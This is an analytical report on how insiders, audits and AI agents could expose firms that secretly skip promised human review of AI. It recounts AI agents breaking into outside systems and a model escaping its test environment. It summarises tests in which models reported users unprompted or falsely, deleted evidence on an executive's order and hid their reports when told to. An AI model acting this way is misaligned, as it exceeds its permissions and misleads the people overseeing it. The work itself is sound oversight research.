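| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim disclosed a break-in, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators showed its scale | 5 days to the victim's disclosure, 9 days to OpenAI's finding, over 6 weeks to METR's report |
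| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | Anthropic found the break-ins in its own records and disclosed them on 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| AI agents gain access to a Medicare portal, one of several incidents involving US government sites | OpenAI disclosed its agents' probing of government sites in September, while it was reviewing their past activity | Probably weeks or months |
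| A Google model escapes its test environment | Google confirmed it after a press report | Unclear |

In all four cases, AI agents got past their limits. None of the companies is known to have secretly removed a promised human review, so the cases are only indirect tests of these ways of detecting a partial defection.

Hugging Face could find intruders on its servers, but a skipped approval usually leaves no victim to notice it. On the other hand, the companies were often unaware of these attacks while they were happening, and employees can't report an attack they don't know about. At least one person knows about a partial defection from the beginning, so insiders could be more useful against it than the table suggests.

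Better automated monitoring might have helped too. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack. That is far faster than any report in the table, but OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what had happened, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. Someone would also still have to respond to the alarm.

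### Willingness to speak and what it costs

Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. In July 2026, Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. She estimated that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier laboratories. In the running example, that share would be three or four of the forty people. But signing a petition with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own manager, and those three or four may not include anyone who has seen the exemption rule.

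The podcast host Wiblin argues that pressure from staff has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing talented people. The response to Coxon's resignation supports his view. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives had much less influence, perhaps because they did so privately, which let the company ignore them without anyone else knowing.

The known consequences vary widely. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, and Coxon gave up unvested equity. Wang, Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs, for reasons still in dispute. The two employees who warned about monitoring spoke to the press anonymously, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI punished them. These people are unusual, because researchers at leading AI companies can often find other well-paid work. A contractor who approves payments for an hourly wage may not be able to take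 the same risk.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, its remaining staff can't check them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, so his account isn't independent, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they aren't breaking it too.

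Resigning also limits detection because someone who leaves can speak more freely about the past but can no longer see what the company does next. If an engineer resigned to protest 50 skipped approvals, she couldn't tell anyone whether the number later fell to zero or rose to 200.

### Warning of danger and reporting a breach

Coxon and Robinson could warn the public without revealing company secrets, because they were giving their judgement of the risks. To report a specific breach, an insider usually has to say what the company promised, what it did instead and how she knows. A more precise report is more useful to a regulator or a rival, and easier for her employer to call a leak.

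Companies can reduce this problem by saying in advance what staff may share. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and said its employees should share information with them. It excluded some categories, including its models' architecture, because of the high risk of leaks. This rule is clearer than the one Korbak and Balesni say they had to work with, but the exclusion could cover what worried them, a design that makes a model harder to monitor.

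A partial defection may be easier to report within such limits. An engineer could tell an outside assessor that 50 actions a week skip the promised approval, and she wouldn't have to describe the model's design. Her employer might still claim that the exemption rule is a trade secret.

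## Who can report when AI systems do most of the work?

An engineer can report 50 skipped approvals only if the firm still employs an engineer who can see them. A company that fakes sales or dumps waste usually needs people to do it, and any of them might talk. A company that secretly replaces its reviewers with software breaks its promise of human oversight and also removes witnesses. If AI agents took over the reviewing, coding and routine compliance checks in the running example, perhaps six of the forty possible witnesses would remain, and the chance that at least one would speak up would be smaller.

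### How many people used to be close enough

Baker and colleagues counted the names that three companies listed as contributors in their papers on well-known AI models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, so the figures don't show that Gemini needed four times as many people as GPT-4. OpenAI's figures exclude Microsoft staff who helped with the computing infrastructure, and all three lists probably omit many people who maintain data centres, work for suppliers or develop products. But many of the people listed would have known nothing about who approved a particular action. The counts are only a rough baseline from a time when people still wrote most of the code.

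AI companies say that AI systems' share of the work has grown quickly. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second. OpenAI's figures suggest that people are still closely involved. A person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security (September 2026).

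A company whose AI writes 80% of the code may employ as many engineers as before, but each may see less. An engineer who would once have written the exemption rule might now ask an agent to speed up low-risk cases, glance at the result and accept it without recognizing the breach. Her request would still leave a written record, unlike a spoken instruction to a colleague.

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported in June that technology companies had laid off more than 150,000 people that year, some of them explicitly because of AI. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those laid off had reviewed the work of AI systems.

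### Who is left to notice

Even if AI could do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as leaders, data-centre staff and overseers of AI systems. A manager could see that approvals had stopped, but she might have ordered the change herself. A data-centre technician might notice a large undeclared process, but his work on hardware would give him no reason to look at approvals. An agency that supplied reviewers would notice when the firm stopped asking for them.

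People who used to review an AI system's decisions can also report that their reviews stopped. If a firm dismisses its whole review team in March, every member can tell a regulator when the reviews ended, and the firm can no longer fire them for it. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, and they can't be sure that the firm didn't hire another team elsewhere.

As long as a firm honours a promise of human oversight, it also keeps human witnesses in place. The firm in the example would still need its five full-time reviewers, however much of the other work AI does.

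These arguments are strongest against a firm that had a full review team and abolished it. In a partial defection, the 50 skipped reviews would have taken ten hours a week, a quarter of one person's job, so nobody has to leave and there are no former reviewers to come forward. Launching a new service with automated approval from the first day also creates no former reviewers. The service's engineers have never seen a person approve anything on it, and only someone who had read the customer's contract would realise that a step was missing.

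A few trusted people can also keep a secret more easily than a large staff can. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might involve only a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance, and automation lets such a group run a process that once took dozens of people. The remaining staff are likely to be senior and well paid, so they would have a lot to lose if the firm got into trouble.

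They would also be easier to identify. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, since someone agonising over whether to report it may read it repeatedly. If only six people can open the exemption rule, the firm has few suspects even without such a check. Bansal reports that Meta told staff it would track their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models, and that over 1,600 of them signed a petition against the programme. An employee who knows about the tracking may hesitate to open a file she doesn't need for her work, even though Meta's stated purpose isn't to catch whistleblowers.

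### Could AI systems report instead?

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require companies to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. People could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but they would know they had done so and could become whistleblowers themselves.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a narrower idea, an agreement that models will not help violate international treaties. This might stop an agent from writing an exemption rule, but outsiders wouldn't learn that anyone had asked for one. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, that the digital environments they work in should allow it, and that the law should perhaps require it. It recommends doing this within a formal system that verifies reports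 and guards against false ones and deliberate manipulation.

An AI agent could be a good witness in some ways. It could compare all 1,000 actions with their approvals every week, and it has no salary to lose. But researchers have found that models differ widely in what they report and to whom.

#### Tests in 2025

In May 2025 the programmer Theo Browne released SnitchBench, which tests whether AI models contact the authorities or the press when they find evidence of wrongdoing. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the set-up, in which a model works as an internal auditing tool at a drug company, with access to a log and an email program, and reads documents about hidden patient deaths. In one version, which instructs models to act boldly in service of their values, they contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4 contacted the government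 every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

Willison repeated the test once with each of three models. Claude Opus 4 tried to email two government addresses, o4-mini wrote only to the company's compliance and legal staff, and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote to ProPublica and the Wall Street Journal. Claude's email reported at least 12 deaths and o4-mini's reported seven, though both models worked from the same documents. The documents may have contained both figures, but an investigator who received both emails would have to find out which was right. Willison thinks the instruction to act boldly explains the whole result.

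Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, removed that kind of instruction. The models had an ordinary task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and a realistic goal, such as protecting shareholders' interests. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in the files. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, whether a model reported the wrongdoing depended heavily on how much autonomy it had and how complicit the organisation's leaders were.

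Models sometimes tried to report conduct that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models respond partly to how a story is set up. A secret memo and a nervous executive may look like a scandal even if nobody has done anything wrong.

#### Tests in 2026

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*. They wrote 303 scenarios, each with 11 documents, set in companies, schools and police forces, and asked agents built on ten models to summarise the documents. The agents could send emails and were not instructed to report anyone, but those built on six of the ten models sometimes did.

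The table gives the share of runs in which four of those models emailed a government body or someone inside the organisation. "Serious harm" covers problems such as unsafe products. "Internal matters" are problems an organisation would normally handle itself, such as an employee using AI without approval.

| Model | Serious harm: told government | Serious harm: told someone inside | Internal matter: told government | Internal matter: told someone inside |
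|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 1% | 100% | 67% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 43% | 3% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported internal matters to a government body more often than it reported serious harm to one. In the serious harm cases, it wrote to the press in 93% of runs. Fifty missing approvals would probably look most like an internal matter, so without further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would almost always stay silent about them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro might report them to a regulator even if a software fault had caused them.

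None of these scenarios involved an order to hide evidence. *I must delete the evidence* (Thomas Rivasseau, 2026) tested such an order on 16 models in January. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee discovered fraud and planned to tell federal authorities. He then sent a message saying he was trapped and bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive asked the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

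The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, including 85 in which they had first explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence. They tried to get help in only 16 runs, ten of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Like GPT-5.2, two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 never deleted anything, but they mostly just refused. Rivasseau used a single, melodramatic scenario, and some models may have realised that it was a test. Readiness to help in one setting may also be a poor predictor of readiness in another. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, reported nothing in the test by Jeong and colleagues unless instructed to.

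### The trouble with an AI witness

Even a fairly accurate agent could send more false reports than true ones, because the firm reviews most actions properly. If 50 reviews are skipped each week, and an agent flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the properly reviewed actions, it would send 40 true reports and about 48 false ones. Someone with access to the approval records could quickly tell which reports were true, but a regulator without that access could not.

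AI agents report more reliably when they have clear instructions. Jeong and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the agents' instructions to include a procedure for what to report and to whom. Nine of the ten models then reported between 75% and 97% of the scenarios, usually to a suitable recipient. In 27 harmless scenarios, most models made no reports, and the rest made them less than 10% of the time. False reports would probably be more common in new scenarios, because the researchers had used the same 27 to develop the instructions.

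Reports can also reveal information unrelated to a breach. An agent that reads a firm's email can send customers' data or trade secrets to the wrong address, and nobody can recall the message. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current AI systems, partly because of privacy and the risk of leaks, and partly because the systems often see only some of the facts and misunderstand those. In the 2026 test's scenarios about personal matters such as job searches and political activity, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a government body about the employee's behaviour in 61% of runs. In 36% of runs, it reported the employer for spying on staff, sometimes to addresses that weren't on its contact list.

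It is also unclear who should receive the reports. If they stay inside the firm, they may go to the manager who ordered the exemption. Regulators' existing channels are for people, and the SEC already struggles with the many tips it gets. An outside assessor with access to the approval records could probably handle these reports best, especially if the agent sent only each suspicious action's number, not its contents.

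The hardest problem is that the firm controls the model that would report on it. A frontier developer trains its own model. A bank that buys a model can't easily retrain it, but can still write its instructions. Jeong and colleagues needed less than $12 to produce instructions that made most models report, and a firm could presumably make them stay silent just as cheaply.

An instruction could also make the models lie about their reports. Four models always told the truth when the researchers asked whether they had contacted anyone. After the researchers added an instruction to conceal any contact, the models admitted fewer than 10% of their reports.

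Baker and colleagues correctly point out that somebody has to remove the reporting behaviour, but one trusted person could do that by editing a paragraph of the agent's instructions. An outside assessor could plant a skipped approval to see whether the agent reports it, as auditors plant faulty cases to test human reviewers. The firm might still change the instructions after the assessor leaves. Reports from AI agents are therefore more useful as an addition to human witnesses than as a replacement, and most useful where someone other than the firm controls the agent's instructions.

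A firm could even use the same tool against its staff. Jeong and colleagues warn that a company's AI assistant could flag employees who are looking for another job or interested in joining a union.

### Can staff organisation keep witnesses able to speak?

Employees who act together are harder to single out. A union representative could ask management who approved last night's actions without revealing which reviewer raised the question. This lowers the risk for employees who have seen a breach, but it doesn't help detect a breach that no employee has seen.

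The most advanced attempt to unionise AI workers is at Google DeepMind in Britain, where staff voted in May 2026 to form a union, the first at a frontier AI company to do so, according to Garrison Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. They were protesting against military uses of their technology. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* recounts that an open letter and resignations helped end a Pentagon contract in 2018, but a petition with 600 signatures failed to stop a new one in 2026.

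Talks about voluntary union recognition at Google DeepMind failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to take a step towards a formal ballot. About 1,000 staff are eligible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout. On 1 December, Ariella Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a vote covering 1,200 employees was coming soon.

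The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They have weapons and surveillance in mind, but a broad enough right could also help protect oversight. An engineer could decline to write an exemption rule, and her colleagues would then know that someone had asked for one.

Unions are rare in American technology companies. Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* puts union membership at 6% in the US private sector and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Astral Codex Ten, which urges AI staff to organise, argues that they can do so without a recognised union. US labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, so a company can't dismiss them just for planning demands together. Strikes have this protection only if they concern working conditions, which the post takes to include whistleblower protections, audits and the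 staffing of safety teams.

The law would probably protect two reviewers who jointly complained that they had less than five minutes for a 12-minute job. It is less clear whether it would protect engineers who objected to 50 skipped approvals that had no effect on their own work. The law also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, who may make up much of the workforce left after heavy automation.

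Astral Codex Ten says a staff group could also help honest companies, which struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if the group threatened to make a fuss when it was broken. Groups at two rival developers could even agree to refuse the same work, such as building a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, although the post says this might be on the border of legality.

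All of this depends on companies needing their staff. Lovely points out that AI researchers who succeed in automating their own work will lose their leverage before everyone else, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as soon as 2027. Staff who want a say in how many people keep reviewing the work will probably have to win it while they are still hard to replace.

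## What can a rival conclude when no one reports anything?

A rival usually can't conclude much from silence. If nobody reports that a firm has broken its promise of human review, the firm may be keeping it, or its staff may have missed a breach, kept quiet about it or failed to convince anyone. To judge how reassuring the silence is, the rival has to estimate how likely a successful report would have been if the firm were cheating.

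Suppose a competitor has made the same promise as the firm in the running example, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm is secretly skipping 50 reviews a week. A year then passes without a confirmed report.

### From one witness to forty

Take one insider who works close to the process, and suppose that:

- she has a 50% chance of recognising the breach
- if she recognises it, she has a 5% chance of reporting it outside the firm within a year
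- if she reports it, an authority has a 40% chance of confirming it.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1% chance that she exposes the breach (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4). The numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones for broken promises of human oversight.

If forty insiders act independently, the chance that none of them exposes the breach is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, or about 67%. So:

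chance of exposure in a year = 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

With five insiders, the chance of a report is only about 5%, so a firm that replaces most of its witnesses with automation also removes most of its risk of exposure.

The 33% happens to match the estimated share of corporate fraud that comes to light. Employees alone seem to expose a much smaller share, so the example may overstate how often they expose wrongdoing.

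Doubling any one of the three inputs raises the chance of exposure to 55%. The recognition rate can at most double, but the reporting rate can rise much more. If 20% of those who recognised the breach reported it, the chance of exposure would be about 80%. Baker and colleagues point out that employees may know something that contradicts their employer's claims without being aware of any violation, so asking insiders factual questions could also help.

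### What a year of silence is worth

A rival can use Bayes' rule to update its suspicion of a firm when no one reports anything. Suppose there are 100 firms like the suspected one, and 20 are cheating. If each has 40 independent witnesses, confirmed reports will expose about 7 of the 20 cheats within a year. Of the 93 firms with no confirmed report, about 13 are cheating, or 14%. If each firm has five witnesses, reports will expose only one cheat, and 19 of the remaining 99 firms are cheating, or 19%.

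In general, if *s* is the suspicion at the start and *d* is the chance that a cheating firm is exposed:

suspicion after silence = s(1 − d) ÷ [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)]

Nuclear inspectors aim for much better odds, with International Atomic Energy Agency standards calling for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). If the insiders together had a 90% chance of exposing a breach, a year without reports would lower the rival's suspicion from 20% to about 2%. To reach 90%, each of the forty would need a 5.6% chance of exposing the breach, or the firm would need about 230 witnesses with a 1% chance each.

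Governments looking for secret weapons programmes can also use spies, intercepted messages and financial records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests similar methods for AI, but predicts that covert research will be harder to find than past weapons programmes. Only data centres and chips leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. Skipping fifty human approvals would leave even less evidence for a spy to find.

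The rival has to decide whether 14% is low enough for it to keep its own promise, and mathematics can't settle that. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, the two governments' positions on inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed didn't ban underground tests.

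### When fear silences everyone at once

Forty colleagues don't make fully independent decisions about whether to report, because they hear about the same dismissals, answer to the same managers and may have received the same reassurance from the company's lawyers.

Suppose that in half of all cheating firms everyone is too frightened to report, and in the other half each insider has a 2% chance of exposing the breach. The average is still 1% per person, but the overall chance of exposure falls from 33% to about 28%, because half the firms have no chance of being exposed and the rest have a 55% chance each.

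The difference grows with time. The table assumes that each insider's chance stays the same every year and that a frightened workforce stays frightened. In every row, the rival's suspicion starts at 20%.

| Insiders in a cheating firm | Chance of exposure in the first year | Suspicion after one silent year | Suspicion after five silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty, acting independently | 33% | 14% | 3% |
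| Forty, with fear silencing everyone in half of firms | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Five, acting independently | 5% | 19% | 16% |

In the second row, suspicion never falls below 11%, however long the rival waits, because silence gradually rules out only the cheating firms whose staff would speak. After one silent year, about 69% of the cheating firms that remain hidden have staff too frightened to speak, up from 50% at the start. A cheating firm that is still hidden then has only a 17% chance of being exposed in the second year.

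A rival would therefore learn more by checking whether the other firm's engineers feel safe to report than by waiting another year. It could look at whether the firm has punished people who raised concerns, or whether its staff have ever reported a smaller problem.

### How long do secrets last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used real scandals to estimate how often people expose a secret. He wanted to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. His model gives the chance *L* that a secret has come out after *t* years:

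L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *p* is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, and *e* is about 2.718. He treats φ, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year, as a steady yearly rate.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American cases. Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For the NSA, he counted its whole staff of 30,000 over six years, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year.

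At that rate, forty people would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of exposing a secret in a year, and the rival's suspicion would stay at almost exactly 20%. But the rate depends heavily on who counts as knowing the secret:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance per person per year | Chance that one of forty exposes the secret in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The running example | 1% | 33% |
| NSA, counting all 30,000 staff | 0.0004% | 0.02% |
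| FBI, counting 500 forensic staff | 0.02% | 1% |
| FBI, counting only 28 hair analysts | 0.4% | 15% |

The last row applies Grimes's formula to a count of 28 people, which he mentions but doesn't use. That count is probably too low, because Whitehurst exposed problems well beyond hair analysis, but using it instead of 500 multiplies the estimated rate by almost 18.

Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to get a low rate, so that nobody could accuse him of exaggerating how quickly conspiracies fail. He accepts that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about the NSA programme. His lowest rate is therefore a poor guide to forty people who all work close to the hidden practice.

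Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out a bias in the other direction. All three secrets Grimes studied came out, and nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, so the sample could make people look more likely to expose secrets than they are.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden. None of them got the surveillance accepted as fact, and Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. In the running example, the 40% chance of confirmation allows for failures like these, but it could be far too high for a firm whose records appear to be in order.

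Readers of the journal objected to the equations as well as the values, as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) show. Five weeks after publication, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that affected groups whose size changes. The original formula could make the chance that a secret had come out fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible, because an exposed secret doesn't become secret again. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time:

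L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The correction doesn't change the answer for a constant group of forty, but it matters if a firm gradually replaces its staff with AI. If the number of witnesses fell from forty to six after the first year, the chance of exposure within two years would be about 37%, compared with 55% if all forty stayed. The 37% figure leaves out former staff, who could still report what they had seen.

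In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes his model as "memoryless", meaning that people are as likely to expose a secret in its tenth year as in its first. Real whistleblowers may be more likely to report early. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, where a rival wouldn't hear about them.

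If people who stay silent for a year tend to stay silent for good, the rival learns much less from the later years. Suppose each of the forty has a 1% chance of exposing the breach in their first year and none afterwards. After five years without a report, the rival's suspicion would still be 14%, the same as after one year. If the firm replaced ten of the forty every year, eighty people would have gone through a first year by then, and suspicion would fall to about 10%. New staff may also ask why some actions skip review, which longer-serving colleagues may no longer notice.

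Beri and Baker also found that in the 19 cases where they knew when ongoing wrongdoing ended, it had typically lasted about three years. In the running example, half of all breaches would come to light within about 21 months. This is another sign that the example's assumptions about insiders are optimistic, especially as Beri and Baker studied only successful whistleblowers.

### What an audit adds

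The rival can learn much more from an honest decision log than from a year of silence. An auditor who samples 60 actions at random has about a 95% chance of catching the firm (1 − 0.95^60), so a clean result would lower the rival's suspicion from 20% to about 1%.

The same audit cannot succeed if the firm records the skipped reviews as done and the auditor looks only at the log. A clean result then leaves the suspicion at 20%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the auditor learns no more from 600 convincing false entries than from 60.

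The rival won't know which kind of log it is dealing with. If it thinks that half of all cheating firms would falsify their logs, a clean audit lowers its suspicion to about 12%. If none of forty independent insiders then reports anything for a year, its suspicion falls to about 8%, assuming that a firm that falsifies its log is no better than others at keeping its staff quiet.

Sampling is also less likely to catch a smaller defection. If the firm skipped ten reviews a week instead of 50, a sample of 60 actions would include a skipped review only 45% of the time, even if the log were honest. The auditor would need to sample about 300 actions to restore the 95% chance.

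A tip can make the auditor's work much easier. Suppose an engineer tells her that all 50 unreviewed actions are among the 100 that arrive after 6 p.m. If she checks a random sample of five from those 100, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one unreviewed action.

The tip helps even if the log is false. For each of the five cases, the auditor could check whether the named reviewer was at work and had opened the file. Without the tip, she would have to make about 60 checks to have a similar chance of finding a false entry. If each check took two hours, the tip would cut the work from 120 hours to 10. But she would have to act before the firm learned of the tip and started reviewing the evening cases properly.

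Audits also make reports more useful. If an auditor with access to payments and staff rosters could confirm 90% of true reports instead of 40%, the forty insiders' chance of exposing the breach within a year would rise from 33% to about 60%, even if no more of them came forward.

### Why an authority shouldn't act only on reports

If an authority inspects firms only when someone reports them, this can stop people from reporting. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why. In its model, an authority wants to act on an employee's message about a possible wrongdoer, but the wrongdoer can credibly threaten to punish the employee if the authority intervenes.

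If inspections happen only after reports, an inspector's arrival reveals that someone has talked, even if the wrongdoer never sees the report. A manager could warn the one engineer who knows about the exemption rule that she will lose her job if an inspector ever comes, which gives her a reason to stay silent. An authority that responds too readily to reports therefore stops receiving them, and a rival can conclude almost nothing from the silence that follows.

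Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the authority has to blur the link between reports and inspections. For example, it could inspect 80% of the firms that someone reports and 30% of the others, chosen at random. The manager's threat is now weaker, because an inspector might come even if the engineer says nothing:

| Inspection policy | Chance of inspection if she reports | Chance if she stays silent | How much her silence lowers the chance |
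|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a report | 100% | 0% | 100 percentage points |
| Partly random | 80% | 30% | 50 percentage points |

The drawback of this policy is that the authority ignores one report in five, at least for a while, and spends time inspecting firms that nobody has accused. But the random inspections could also find breaches that no insider has noticed.

An experiment on a related problem suggests that this kind of deniability can have a large effect. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone (sample size from J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*). For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell from a recorded complaint whether the worker had really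 made one.

The researchers can still work out the true rate because they know how often the system adds a complaint. If it turns 20% of "no" answers into complaints, and 24% of the final records are complaints, then 5% of workers really complained.

In a later version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment when the survey asked them directly. Adding random complaints raised these rates by 290% and 271%, to about 6% and 7%. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. Removing the names of workers' teams from the answers made no significant difference, so partial anonymity may not be enough to reassure people.

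It also matters whether the worker or a computer adds the randomness. In an older technique, the worker privately flips a coin or does something similar to decide whether to answer truthfully. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predict that this won't produce informative answers when people fear retaliation. A frightened worker can ignore the coin and answer "no". She has no such control when a computer randomly records some "no" answers as complaints.

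If deniability also quadrupled the share of insiders who report a broken promise, from 5% to 20%, the chance of exposure in the running example would rise from 33% to about 80%. The effect might be much smaller, because the factory workers only had to answer a question about something that had happened to them. An engineer would have to approach an authority on her own initiative about something that may have harmed nobody.

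### What a report is worth

The calculations so far assume that nobody reports an honest firm. If each of an honest firm's forty insiders instead had a 0.2% chance a year of reporting a breach that didn't happen, through misunderstanding or malice, about 8% of honest firms would receive at least one false report a year.

In a cheating firm, each insider has a 2.5% chance of recognising the breach and reporting it outside (0.5 × 0.05), so about 64% of cheating firms would attract at least one report. If 20 of 100 firms cheat, about 13 of them and 6 of the honest firms would have a report against them. An unchecked report therefore raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the firm is cheating from 20% to about 67%.

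This figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Rival's suspicion at the start | Chance that an insider at an honest firm makes a false report | Suspicion after an unchecked report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% a year | 67% |
| 20% | 1% a year | 32% |
| 2% | 0.2% a year | 14% |

In the last row, most reported firms are honest, because honest firms far outnumber dishonest ones. A rival that dropped its own human reviews after one unchecked report would usually be reacting to a breach that hadn't happened.

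A report is much stronger evidence when an authority has checked and confirmed it. Suppose the authority confirms 40% of true reports and mistakenly confirms 5% of false ones. Under the assumptions in the first row, a confirmed report would raise a rival's suspicion from 20% to about 95%.

A rival that hears about unconfirmed reports can also learn more when there are none. Only 36% of cheating firms would go a whole year without any report, so a year without one lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that a firm is cheating to about 9%. A rival that hears only about confirmed reports can't tell a year with no reports from a year in which engineers made reports that nobody could confirm.

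Several reports aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one. Three reviewers may have heard the same rumour, or each may have waited until the others were ready to speak. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who may harm several people, each of whom can report it. If the punishment is very large compared with the benefit of the crime, the offender becomes less willing to harm one person after harming another. A victim then has reason to think that she is the only one and that nobody will support her account. People are also more willing to report when they expect others to, so their reports partly reflect those expectations. In the model, this can make reports almost worthless as evidence and crime common. One remedy is a smaller punishment.

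The model only partly fits partial defection. The forty insiders work around the same hidden practice, so if one has seen it, others probably have too. But they could still wait for each other to report it, particularly if a confirmed breach would ruin the firm and all of them would lose their jobs. A rival that demands a ruinous penalty for any broken promise may therefore make its competitor's staff less willing to report one.

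## How could rival firms or states run a shared reporting programme?

Rivals could agree that their staff will regularly meet a neutral inspector in private, read part of what their employer has declared, and say whether it matches their work. Nobody seems to have run such a programme for an AI agreement, but researchers have worked out many of the details. In arms control, insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes, though one insider lied about a weapons programme that did not exist.

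### What researchers have proposed

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed design. It is meant for agreements between states, so they assume that a government may try to block or alter a whistleblower's messages. Encrypted email doesn't help much if an engineer works under a camera or on a computer that someone has tampered with. Each side would therefore have to send relevant employees on short visits to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps near the employees' offices. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower's wouldn't stand out.

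During the visit, the employee would use a closely supervised computer to read her employer's declarations about her own work. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The inspectors would know that she had read the declarations, but they wouldn't learn the secrets in them. She would then answer questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. She could describe a violation and suggest where to look, but she couldn't hand over code, data or models.

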